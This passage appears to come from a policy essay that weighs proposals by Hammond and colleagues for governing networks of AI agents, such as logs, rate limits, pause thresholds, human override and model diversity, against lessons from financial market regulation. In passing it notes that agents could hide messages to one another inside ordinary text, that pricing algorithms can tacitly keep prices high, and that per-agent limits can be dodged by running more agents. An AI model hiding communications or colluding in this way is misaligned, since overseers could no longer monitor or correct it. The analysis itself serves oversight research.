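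*Institutional AI* suggests public logs, so that no agent knows much more than the others. But in markets, rivals use public trades to find large orders, and spoofing in Korea fell once the exchange stopped publishing order totals. A public log of how an agent bargains would similarly help rivals beat it. Private logs would avoid this, but they would still contain personal details from negotiations and would be scattered among many companies. Investigators might not understand them either, since Hammond and colleagues warn that agents could hide messages to each other inside ordinary text.

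**Rate limits.** Spreads widened after Canada and Italy began charging for excessive messages, but hardly changed after Oslo did. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how often agents can update what they have learned and how many agents interact, perhaps by raising the price of access when a system is crowded. These limits could help a website overwhelmed by shopping agents. They would do little against exploitation that needs few messages, as with the seller who asks for $1,400. A limit per agent is also easy to get around by running more agents.

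Price bands can halt trading regardless of what causes a price to fall. Hammond and colleagues propose that AI agents also be made to pause or return to their earlier strategies when a system's behavior passes some threshold. Exchanges can base that threshold on price, but a network of agents that book travel, order supplies and pay bills has no single number to watch and no single operator who could stop it. Pausing only part of the network could cause new problems, as uneven trading halts did in US markets in August 2015. An agent could also be stopped after paying for a flight but before paying for the hotel.

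Relying on a person to decide when to stop isn't a complete answer either. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an American missile defence system wrongly targeted a British aircraft over Iraq. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it, and both people on board died. Citigroup's trader dismissed a warning without reading all of it. An automatic limit doesn't depend on a tired or hurried person, but somebody still has to choose the right limit beforehand.

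**Variety of models.** Similarity helped spread the losses of August 2007 and helped learning programs keep prices high in simulations by Cartea and co-authors. Hammond and colleagues recommend using different underlying models, watching for agents that behave alike, and releasing updates gradually so that a fault doesn't reach every agent at once. The Bank of England's committee is also concerned about shared models, but notes that AI could let investment managers offer more customised products, which might make investors less alike.

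Buying agents from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent a shared failure. The funds of 2007 were separate firms that had built their own models, but they had learned from similar data and reached similar conclusions. AI companies also train on much of the same text, and some train on the output of each other's models. A less common model may be weaker, and its users could lose more to exploitation each day than they would ever lose in a shared failure. Few shoppers would accept that to make the whole system safer, so a regulator or large platform would probably have to encourage variety and test whether the agents behave differently.
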